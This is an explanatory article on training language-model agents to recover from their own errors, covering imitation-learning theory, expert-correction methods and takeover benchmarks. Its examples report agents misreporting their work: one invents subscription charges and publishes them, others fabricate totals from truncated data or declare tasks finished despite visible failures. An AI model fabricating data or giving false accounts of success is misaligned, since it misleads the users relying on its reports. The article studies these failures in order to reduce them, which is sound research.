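# Training language-model agents to recover from their own errors

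## What recovery from an agent's own error involves

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment in repeated steps, reading an observation and issuing an action each time. The environment may be a computer terminal, a desktop or phone screen, a web page, or a set of software tools that the model calls by name. The desktop tasks in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) need more than sixty steps on average. During long tasks like these, agents make mistakes such as saving a file in the wrong place, misreading a screen, or stopping before the work is done. Error recovery is the ability to complete the task from the state the mistake left behind.

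Even strong agents often fail to recover from their own errors. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 completed 85% of those desktop tasks from a normal start, but when Hu and colleagues restarted it partway through its own failed runs, it recovered in only about 22% of them. The failed runs came from the tasks it had found hardest, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. Recovery training tries to close this gap by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

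### The agent loop

A run starts from an instruction, *u*. At step *i* the environment is in a state *s*ᵢ, which on a computer takes in every file, database, running process and open window. The agent sees only part of that state, the observation *o*ᵢ: a screenshot, say, or the text that the last command printed. It also has the history *h*ᵢ₋₁ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁), the record of its observations and actions so far. Its policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible action given all of this, and the agent draws its next action from that distribution:

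*a*ᵢ ∼ π( · | *u*, *o*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Each action moves the environment to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Most current agents also write some reasoning before each action. The reasoning does not change the environment, but it stays in the record and so affects what the agent does later. The full record of one run is called a trajectory.

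*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the loop in much this way, as a partially observable Markov decision process. Partial observability is the important part for recovery, because an action can change a file or a database entry without any observation showing the change for another thirty steps. Until then, the agent can only use its history to work out whether the state is still the one its plan assumed.

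### One wrong step, two runs

In an invented example, an agent is asked to extract the distinct visitor addresses from the log `/srv/app/access.log`, save them as `/srv/app/reports/ips.txt`, pack the `reports` folder into an archive, and then delete the log. The agent moves to `/tmp` to sort the addresses, runs `mkdir -p reports` there, and writes its list to `reports/ips.txt`. Both paths are relative, so the file ends up in a second folder, `/tmp/reports`. No error appears. The agent then packs `/srv/app/reports` and lists the contents of the archive, which show only an empty folder.

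In one run the agent reads that line, writes that the archive exists, deletes the log and reports success. Every command has worked, but the archive is empty, the log is gone, and the only copy of the list is in a temporary folder that the machine may clear at its next restart. This is blind continuation, which means acting on the old plan after an unexpected observation without reasoning about the mismatch. The term is descriptive, not standard, though Bu and colleagues write of agents "blindly continuing erroneous actions".

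In the other run, the agent writes a few sentences before its next command. It notes that the archive should contain `ips.txt` but doesn't. The packing command reported no error, so it reasons that the file is probably missing from the folder itself. It recalls writing the file with a relative path after moving to `/tmp`, and decides to check both places before deleting anything. This kind of text is a reflection trace, which is reasoning written before the next action that identifies a mismatch, explains it and changes the plan. The agent then lists both folders, finds the stray file, moves it, rebuilds the archive and lists the archive's contents again before deleting the log.

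Recovery here has four parts. First, the agent has to notice that a one-line listing indicates an error. Second, it has to locate the cause, which is the step before the packing command. Hu and colleagues define the root-cause step as the first step that the agent never reverses and without which it could still have finished the task. In the example, that is the write from `/tmp`. Third, the agent has to repair both the file and the archive, since the error has already spread from the file to the archive. Finally, it has to resume the original task at the right point, with the sorting done and the deletion still to do.

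An agent can handle some of these parts well and fail at another. For example, it might notice the empty archive, add the file directly from `/tmp`, and continue. The listing would then look right, but the `reports` folder would still be empty. Hu and colleagues call this "symptom patching", and their desktop runs contain far worse cases. In one, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real billing profiles at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and in the draft of an online post. If the agent had corrected only the post, the memo would still have been wrong and the agent still would not have read the true figures.

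Bu and colleagues offer some evidence that noticing an error and repairing it are different skills. They compared GPT 5.1 working alone with GPT 5.1 as the planner for a second model, Jedi-7B, which turned its plans into actions on the screen. Each setup acknowledged an inherited error in about 34% of cases, but starting immediately after the error, GPT 5.1 alone completed 23% of tasks and the pair completed 56%. Bu and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary for recovery but not sufficient. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but don't establish that it is necessary, since the pair completed more tasks than it showed awareness in. The awareness measure counts only what an agent writes immediately after taking over, so it misses agents that notice the error later or correct their course without comment.

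### Whose error it is, and whether anything shows it

The misplaced file is a policy-induced error, meaning that it came from the agent's own decision. A tool fault comes from outside, as when a service times out or a query returns half its rows. Such faults are fairly common. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24,510 of the 177,700 tool returns logged from agents running on nine public benchmarks, about one in seven, were errors. The paper also counts a user who interrupts to correct the agent as a source of observations the agent had not planned for.

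After a timeout, retrying or trying another route may be enough, because the plan may still be sound and the environment intact. When the agent itself makes an error, it may have left the environment in the wrong state, and it bases its next action on a history that contains the reasoning that led to the mistake.

Agents are much more likely to notice an error if it raises a message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted single faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values.

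In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how agents respond to tool failures, using a real file system and real databases. When denied permission to read a file, the agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and asserted a wrong answer in 15.3%. When given a truncated but plausible result, they asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this mechanism "silent ingestion" because the agent accepts the bad data on first contact and builds on it.

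In both experiments, the faults were in the tools. Agents' own errors are, if anything, more often silent. Hu and colleagues traced 619 failed desktop runs to their root causes and classed only 19% as execution errors, such as a misplaced click. The rest were errors in perception, planning or deciding when to stop. These raised no immediate warning on the screen and spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the final step.

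An error message can alert an agent to a failure without leading it to the cause, as two terminal runs in *ReTerm* (2026), by Xie, Feng and colleagues, illustrate. The task was to start a virtual machine that accepts connections on port 2222. An early launch had left a stopped process holding the port, so the next launch failed with an error about port forwarding. Xie and colleagues let two versions of one model continue from this point, one that had practised recovery in training and one that had not. The version without that practice read the error but kept relaunching with different processor, display and network settings, none of which resolved the conflict. The other looked up which process was listening on port 2222, found the earlier machine, killed it, relaunched, and confirmed that the port was open.

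A second pair shows an error that produces no error message. The agent had to build a web page that triggers an alert by itself, but it chose a link that a person would need to click. Its test script printed nothing and exited normally, and the agent's own command then printed "SUCCESS". The version without recovery practice accepted that message and submitted the page. The version with recovery practice noted that the script had never reported a test result, opened the page in a real browser, and saw no alert. Its next candidate page failed the same check, so it had identified the problem but not yet solved it.

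### How agents are trained

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher carries out tasks, and developers keep the trajectories that succeed. They then adjust the student to make the teacher's response to each recorded situation more probable. In the notation above, training minimises the sum of −log π(*a*ᵢ | *u*, *o*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁) over the recorded steps, where *a*ᵢ now includes the teacher's reasoning as well as its command. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes this as the dominant pattern in the field, with the student copying the full text of the teacher's output. The trajectories are usually clean, meaning that they succeed without notable errors. A student trained on them has seen many archives with files inside and hardly any empty ones, and it encounters the empty ones only when its own mistakes start to compound.

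Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of the teacher's text. The model attempts a task, a verifier (a program or another model) checks the outcome, and training makes the actions of successful runs more probable. The objective is to maximise the expected reward over the model's own outputs. In GRPO, the variant that Xie and colleagues build on, the model attempts each task several times, and each run's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 runs out of 16 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each successful run gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The weight applies to the whole run, so when a run goes wrong and recovers, the mistake gets the same weight as the repair.

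Training often uses the two methods in sequence. *ZeroHero* (2026), which trains very small agents from scratch, first has them imitate a larger model's successful runs and then updates them on rewards they earn in the same environment. *SuffiCE* (2026) calls learning from such rewards a new mainstream paradigm for agents. Both methods can include examples of recovery, since a teacher's trajectory can contain a corrected mistake and a verifier will reward a run that goes wrong but still succeeds. But training may include few such runs unless someone arranges for them to occur.

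### ReAct and Reflexion

The idea that an agent should reason about surprises predates attempts to train agents to do so. In 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced *ReAct*, a method in which an agent writes thoughts between its actions. They treated a thought as a kind of action that adds to the agent's context without changing its environment, and they listed handling exceptions among its uses. In their example, a cook who finds no salt decides to use soy sauce instead. They did not train the model, Google's PaLM-540B, in the main experiments. It learned the format from a few examples in its prompt.

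Thoughts between actions did not reliably help the agent recover from its errors. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed question-answering runs by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including frequent cases in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories, selected for correct final answers rather than for recovery along the way. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether the interleaved reasoning had produced the method's gains, and attributed them to the close similarity between the prompt examples and the test tasks.

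*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) moved the critique to between whole attempts. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it during the next attempt. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the method solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. It removed nearly all cases of a typical failure in which the agent acts as though it holds an object it never picked up and cannot trace the mistake. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method to web interfaces. After a signal such as "no change" or "failed", the model names its earliest mistake and suggests a replacement, and the agent then restarts the task using that replacement.

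With these methods, the agent doesn't have to do two of the four parts of recovery. It doesn't have to notice the problem unaided, because in one version of Reflexion a fixed rule triggers a critique when the same action has produced the same response more than three times or the attempt has exceeded thirty actions. Kraishan observes that the method assumes something has already identified the problem. The agent also doesn't repair anything, because Shinn and colleagues reset the environment before each new attempt. In the terminal example, the reset would restore the log and empty `/tmp`, and the agent would start again with a note advising it to use full paths, whereas on a real machine the log would stay deleted.

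Reflexion also leaves the model's weights unchanged, by design. It stores its lessons in the prompt, where Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three, so an agent that starts a new task without those lessons is no better at recovering than before.

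## Why agents trained on successful runs carry on after an error

Suppose a developer trains a student on a thousand clean runs of the archive task. In every run, the listing shows `ips.txt`, and the teacher's next command deletes the log. The student could fit these runs equally well by learning to delete the log only when the listing shows the file, or by learning to delete it after any listing. These policies differ only when the archive is empty, which never happens in the teacher's runs, so training can't distinguish between them.

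Once deployed, the student acts on histories that it produced itself, and these follow a different distribution from the histories in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. When the student reaches an unfamiliar state, it has no other examples to follow, so it is likely to favour whatever action came next in the clean runs. The result is blind continuation, in which the student carries on as if it had made no error.

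### How one mistake compounds

Researchers worked out the cost of this mismatch before language-model agents existed. Let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the agent is off course, and let *J* be the expected cost of a whole run of *T* steps. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that

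*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + ε*T*²

In the proof, the learner visits only states that the expert would also have visited until it makes its first mistake. Its chance of making that mistake at a given step is therefore at most its error rate on the expert's states at that step. Over the run, these chances add up to at most ε*T*. After the mistake, the learner may be in states that training never covered, where nothing limits its error rate. The proof therefore assumes the maximum loss on every remaining step, which adds up to at most *T*. Multiplying this by the ε*T* limit on the chance of a mistake gives a bound of ε*T*². If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be ε*T*.

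*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems show this quadratic growth. In one example, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and errs 2% of the time when the previous item is correct. Over 50 items, it would average one mistake if it were always given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous outputs, the paper's formula gives an average of about 14.6 mistakes.

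### Asking the expert about the learner's states

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first imitates the expert's runs. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would take there. These labels are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can also take control of some steps, since a poor learner reaches states that a better one would never see. In the archive task, the learner would reach the empty archive and the expert would label that state with a search for the missing file, which would be enough to distinguish the two policies that the clean runs could not.

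For a learner with error rate ε on its own states, Ross and colleagues proved that

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *u*ε*T*

where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see why, start with a run that the expert controls throughout. Let the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each change hands over one more step and adds at most *u*, multiplied by the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert there. The *T* changes together add at most *u*ε*T*. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound up to a constant, with ε now the error rate of the best available policy on all the collected states.

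The gain depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. An expert needs two or three commands to move a misplaced file, so *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If the agent has deleted the only copy of the data, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again ε*T*². The two values of ε also differ, because a DAgger learner has to match the expert in states that follow a mistake as well as in error-free ones, which may be harder.

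### Whether imitation needs the expert's help

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed the −log π objective for a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If the learner is able to represent the expert exactly, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

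8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the run, *T*, does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then *R* = *T* and the shortfall grows linearly with *T*, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem in which mistakes are easy to recover from, but no method can improve on growth of order *T*/*n*, even with expert labels.

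This doesn't contradict the older bound, which takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and show that this chance shrinks with more demonstrations, however long the run is. A learner that almost never departs from the expert has little need to know how to recover.

Their assumptions only partly fit language-model agents. A small student probably can't represent a much larger teacher exactly, and teachers usually sample their actions at random. With a random expert, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with *T*², although Foster and colleagues show that expert labels don't remove that growth without further assumptions. They also write that online imitation probably has practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain.

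Measurements suggest that students do drift from their teacher. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two coding agents trained to imitate it worked on ten software bugs. They converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising, while two samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together throughout. The measurement does not show how many failures the drift caused.

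### What a chance of recovery is worth

A model with two states shows how much recovery can matter. At each step an agent on course leaves it with probability ε, and an agent off course returns with probability *r*. If *p*ₜ is the chance of being on course after *t* steps, then

*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)*p*ₜ + *r*(1 − *p*ₜ)

Starting from *p*₀ = 1, the solution is

*p*ₜ = *r*/(*r* + ε) + [ε/(*r* + ε)] · (1 − ε − *r*)ᵗ

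With ε = 0.02, this gives:

| Chance of returning per step (*r*) | On course after 50 steps | On course after 200 steps | Expected steps off course in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 18.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3.0 |

An agent with *r* = 0.05 recovers slowly, taking 20 steps on average to get back on course. It is still more likely to be on course after 50 steps than an agent that makes half as many mistakes but never recovers, for which the probability is 0.61. The gap widens in longer runs, because the probability of being on course falls towards zero without recovery but levels off at *r*/(*r* + ε) with any fixed *r* above zero.

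The probability of being on course levels off only if every error is reversible. Suppose each step off course also carries a 5% chance of permanent damage, such as a deleted log. An agent with *r* = 0.3 is then on course with probability 0.83 after 50 steps and 0.55 after 200, instead of 0.94 at both points.

Errors can also become harder to undo over time, as when the missing file leads to an empty archive, so *r* should fall the longer an error goes unnoticed. Runs have a limited number of steps, so an agent that spends 20 of its 50 steps recovering from an error may run out with much of the task unfinished.

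Real runs can also contain several errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of the difference, but the results suggest that one unrepaired error can be enough to make a run fail.

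The model also keeps ε the same before and after a mistake. Experiments on language models show that this is often wrong.

### How earlier errors lead to new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors make further errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error did not count again.

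The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, but errors in the history affected them no less. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but became less accurate as the history included more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

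Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. They also found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for a running total but is of limited use to an agent that has to find a misplaced file, because the cause of the problem is in its history.

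The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

Later work found related effects in other models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed two wrong answers in the earlier turns of a conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without those answers barely predicted its accuracy with them (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.73. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents repeated a failed tool call word for word on 19% of test items after seeing it fail. They produced that call on none of the items before the failure entered their history. The error message, which was meant to steer the agent away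 from the call, came with a copy of it.

Removing errors from an agent's history can improve its later performance, but it can do harm when the environment still contains the error. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often from that point on when their failed turns were removed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the harm in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They collected 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, restored each one exactly, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history unchanged, the new agent got 50% of the next few open entries right. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. When they kept the error visible and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value,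 the agent got 66% right, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

The two results are compatible if the harm from removing an error from the history depends on whether the error had a lasting effect. *The Cost of Failure* studied calls that failed to execute. These often change nothing, so the agent loses little when they are removed. A wrong entry in a grid stays there, and the history is the agent's best evidence of it. Such errors are common even when the history is not edited. In 1,350 ordinary runs on the same benchmark, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

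### Errors in a model's own text

Models also respond differently to an error depending on who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The simplest of the three test sets contains statements such as that 1 + 1 is 3. The others contain faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Tsui defines the blind spot as

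1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On school mathematics problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was the user's, so they were clearly able to correct it, but only 18% of the time when the error was their own. Claude Sonnet 4 did better overall but still corrected only 43% of the trivial errors in its own text, compared with almost all of those in the user's.

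Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut it by 76.0%, but part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users. On the school mathematics problems, its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65% to 56%, while its accuracy after its own errors rose from 2% to 36%. Most of the change was therefore real improvement, which is direct evidence that examples containing corrections teach models to correct themselves.

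Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may not have been able to correct the rest. Models trained to reason show little or no blind spot.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that, in nine models, agents were much more likely to openly reject a wrong claim when it was moved from their own thoughts to a message from a user or tool. Moving the claim did not improve the final answers, because agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Some apparent failures to correct an error are therefore cases where the agent corrected it without saying so.

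### Expert correction for language-model agents

Several groups have adapted DAgger to language-model agents. Lauffer and colleagues let a student begin a software task and then, at a random point within the first 30 turns, handed control to a teacher without telling the teacher that another model had written the earlier steps. They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests. They left the student's turns in the context but excluded them from the training loss (loss masking), so the student learned from the teacher's response to the bad position and not from the steps that led to it.

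The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A 32-billion-parameter student model solved 31.2% of them before this training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 additional complete teacher runs. A mixture of 961 teacher runs and 961 handed-over runs raised the result to 39.0% with about a third fewer examples, and adding more teacher runs to the mixture raised it to 40.0%. Without loss masking, the result fell to 31.8%, which erased almost all of the gain. Masking made no difference for a smaller student.

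Some runs that passed the tests were still poor training data because the agent had read the same files over and over. These runs made up under 4% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered the student's result from 40.0% to 36.4%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, chosen at random, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn, including those it took itself. On 466 of the same software issues, a student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% for one trained to imitate complete teacher runs. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 27.3% and 22.9%. At both sizes, students trained with a single handover partway through the run, similar to Lauffer and colleagues' method,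 scored between the two.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. As expected from covariate shift, the difference with ordinary imitation fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

Both groups counted tasks solved from a normal start and did not measure recovery directly. A student can raise that count by making fewer mistakes as well as by repairing more of them. Lauffer and colleagues' analysis of failures gives some reason for caution about crediting the gains to recovery. Among runs in which the 32-billion-parameter student never submitted a solution, the share stuck in a loop was 58.0% before training and still 53.7% in the best version.

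Expert labels also cost money, since a large model has to act or comment in every run. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) treats the teacher's output as limited and studies where to use it. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026), the teacher takes over after a fixed 5 or 10 student turns. On five sets of agent tasks, this method led to more frequent success in fewer turns than the other online methods tested, with the largest gain in the hardest environment.

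DAgger also relies on an expert that acts well wherever the learner ends up. A language-model teacher reads the student's history before acting, so the errors in it can mislead the teacher too. *State-OPD* (2026) removed the student's reasoning from the history and found that the teacher then succeeded more often from the same states, with larger gains at later turns. If the teacher continues from the student's mistake without correcting it, its label trains the student to do the same. Lauffer and colleagues kept only successful runs, which removes some of these labels but leaves those in runs that succeeded despite the mistake.

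## Where recovery fails: noticing, locating and repairing the error

Researchers measure recovery directly by placing an agent in a run that has already gone wrong and checking whether it still finishes the task. They can also vary how late the agent takes over and how much they tell it, to see which part of recovery fails.

### The takeover test

The test starts from a failed run, recorded action by action. Annotators find the root-cause step and correct any unrelated slips before it, so that the run contains a single error. The testers then restore the computer to its original state and replay the recorded actions through the root-cause step and for *d* steps after it, where *d* is a chosen number called the takeover depth. An agent then takes control and receives the replayed steps as its own history. The recovery rate is the share of these runs in which the agent completes the task.

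Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state, so testers switch off automatic updates and notifications and discard runs they can't reproduce.

In the archive example, the root-cause step is the write from `/tmp`. At depth 0, the agent takes over immediately after that step and sees nothing unusual. At depth 1, it has also packed the empty folder, and at depth 2, it can see the listing of the empty archive. At greater depths, the agent has more to undo, but it can also see the first sign of the error.

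Bu and colleagues built their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, in this way from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. It has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error, at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5. The table shows results for five agents, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Acknowledged the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
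| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

All of these agents did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. Bu and colleagues suggest this is because the environment drifts further from the goal and the longer faulty history misleads the agent. Their paper describes depth 0 inconsistently, as both the state just after the root-cause action and the correct steps alone. However, success also fell between depths 1 and 5, and the inconsistency doesn't affect that comparison. Errors in planning and in judging progress were much harder to recover from than slips such as a misplaced click.

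Agents other than GPT 5.1 also show that awareness of an error doesn't guarantee recovery. Qwen3-VL-Plus acknowledged the error almost twice as often as Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 but completed about as many tasks at depth 0. GUI-Owl-7B acknowledged hardly any errors, yet completed more than a quarter of the tasks at that depth.

Other researchers have applied the idea outside the desktop. According to Hu and colleagues, Recovery-Bench, a 2025 workshop paper by Shangyin Tan and others, tests how agents continue after mistakes in a terminal.

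### Long tasks across several applications

At depth 5, the agent can still see the screenshot of the original mistake. To study what happens much later, Hu and colleagues built OS-RecoveryEval from 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer with a bank, a calendar, a shop and other applications. Six models attempted each task three times. When a model failed all three attempts, the researchers kept the best one, which gave them 619 failures. Ten graduate students located the root causes.

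Replaying these failures to depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 produced 2,250 takeover states. Each model took over only its own failures and saw only the 20 most recent screenshots. It ran once from each state under each of three conditions: with no hint, with a hint that an earlier step contained an error, and with a hint that also identified the step, the application and the type of error. The table gives the results in percent, pooled over all depths.

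| Model | Takeover states | Noticed the error, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, told an error exists | Recovered, told where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7 | 21.7 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 41.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 31.4 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
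| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An error counts as noticed here if the agent notices it at any point after takeover, a more generous measure than GUI-RobustEval's. Even so, no model noticed more than 38% of its errors. GPT 5.5 took an average of 9 steps to notice an error when it took over at depth 0 and noticed at all, while EvoCUA-32B took 42.

The kinds of error help explain the low figures. Perception errors, in which the agent misjudges the screen or its own progress, caused 36% of the failures. In one run, EvoCUA-32B typed a command that never reached the terminal, described it as still running, and waited 96 times at an empty prompt until its steps ran out. Termination errors, such as stopping too early or running out of steps, made up 24%. Another 21% were planning errors, such as inventing data or working on the wrong records. The remaining fifth were execution errors,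 the only kind that usually shows on the next screen.

### Which errors the hints help with

The hints help distinguish a failure to notice an error from a failure to locate it. If an agent recovers when told only that an error exists, it had failed to notice the error. If it also needs to be told where the error is, it couldn't find the cause by itself.

At depth 0, the six models recovered from 48 of the 619 failures without a hint, 63 when told that an error existed, and 86 when told where it was. The gains came from different kinds of error:

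- **Execution errors** accounted for 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries, and neither hint raised that number. The agents either saw the slip and fixed it or failed regardless.
- **Perception errors** accounted for 13 of the 15 recoveries added by the first hint. Once warned, agents looked again at details they had misread.
- **Planning errors** produced no unaided recoveries at all, but 19 of the 23 added by the location. A flawed plan may contradict nothing on the screen, so a general warning gives the agent little to search for.
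- **Termination errors** produced only two recoveries even with the location. Agents rarely gave up the belief that they had finished, or broke out of a loop.

Across all depths, the three strongest models together recovered from 18% of their 383 states without a hint, 24% with the warning and 37% with the location. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding the cause is the main obstacle to diagnosis. The gain from the location is large enough to be convincing, but the six-point gain from the warning is only about twice its standard error, and that calculation treats every state as independent even though many come from the same failure. The location hint also names the type of error, so it gives the agent part of the diagnosis.

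Even when told where the error was, these three models failed to finish the task in 63% of runs, so locating the error can't be the only obstacle.

### Patching the symptom

The subscription audit from the first section shows what a repair can require. The agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, left the bank at step 14 without opening any of the seven automatic payments. It wrote four invented subscriptions into the memo at step 32, saved it at step 54 and published the post at step 64.

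An agent that takes over at depth 25 starts at step 39. The memo on its screen contains an ordinary list of subscriptions, and its 20 screenshots go back only to about step 20, so none of them shows the bank. To repair the error, the agent has to question where the figures came from, reopen the bank, read the seven payments and replace the list. Correcting a price in the memo or rewording the post would fix only a symptom, because the agent still wouldn't have the true figures.

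Hu and colleagues measured how often agents returned to the application where an error began, using 1,539 states where the error had spread to at least one other application. Without a hint, agents returned in only 33% of runs. In the other runs they worked on later outputs, and none of those runs recovered. The warning raised the share that returned to 39%. Giving the location raised it to 93%, which is unsurprising because that hint names the application.

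In all three conditions, only about one in ten of the runs that returned went on to complete the task. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that repair is a separate obstacle, but 83% of all takeover states came from the three weakest models, which completed between 5% and 18% of tasks from a normal start. Many of these models' runs may have failed on the rest of the task rather than on the repair.

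### When the mistake is no longer in view

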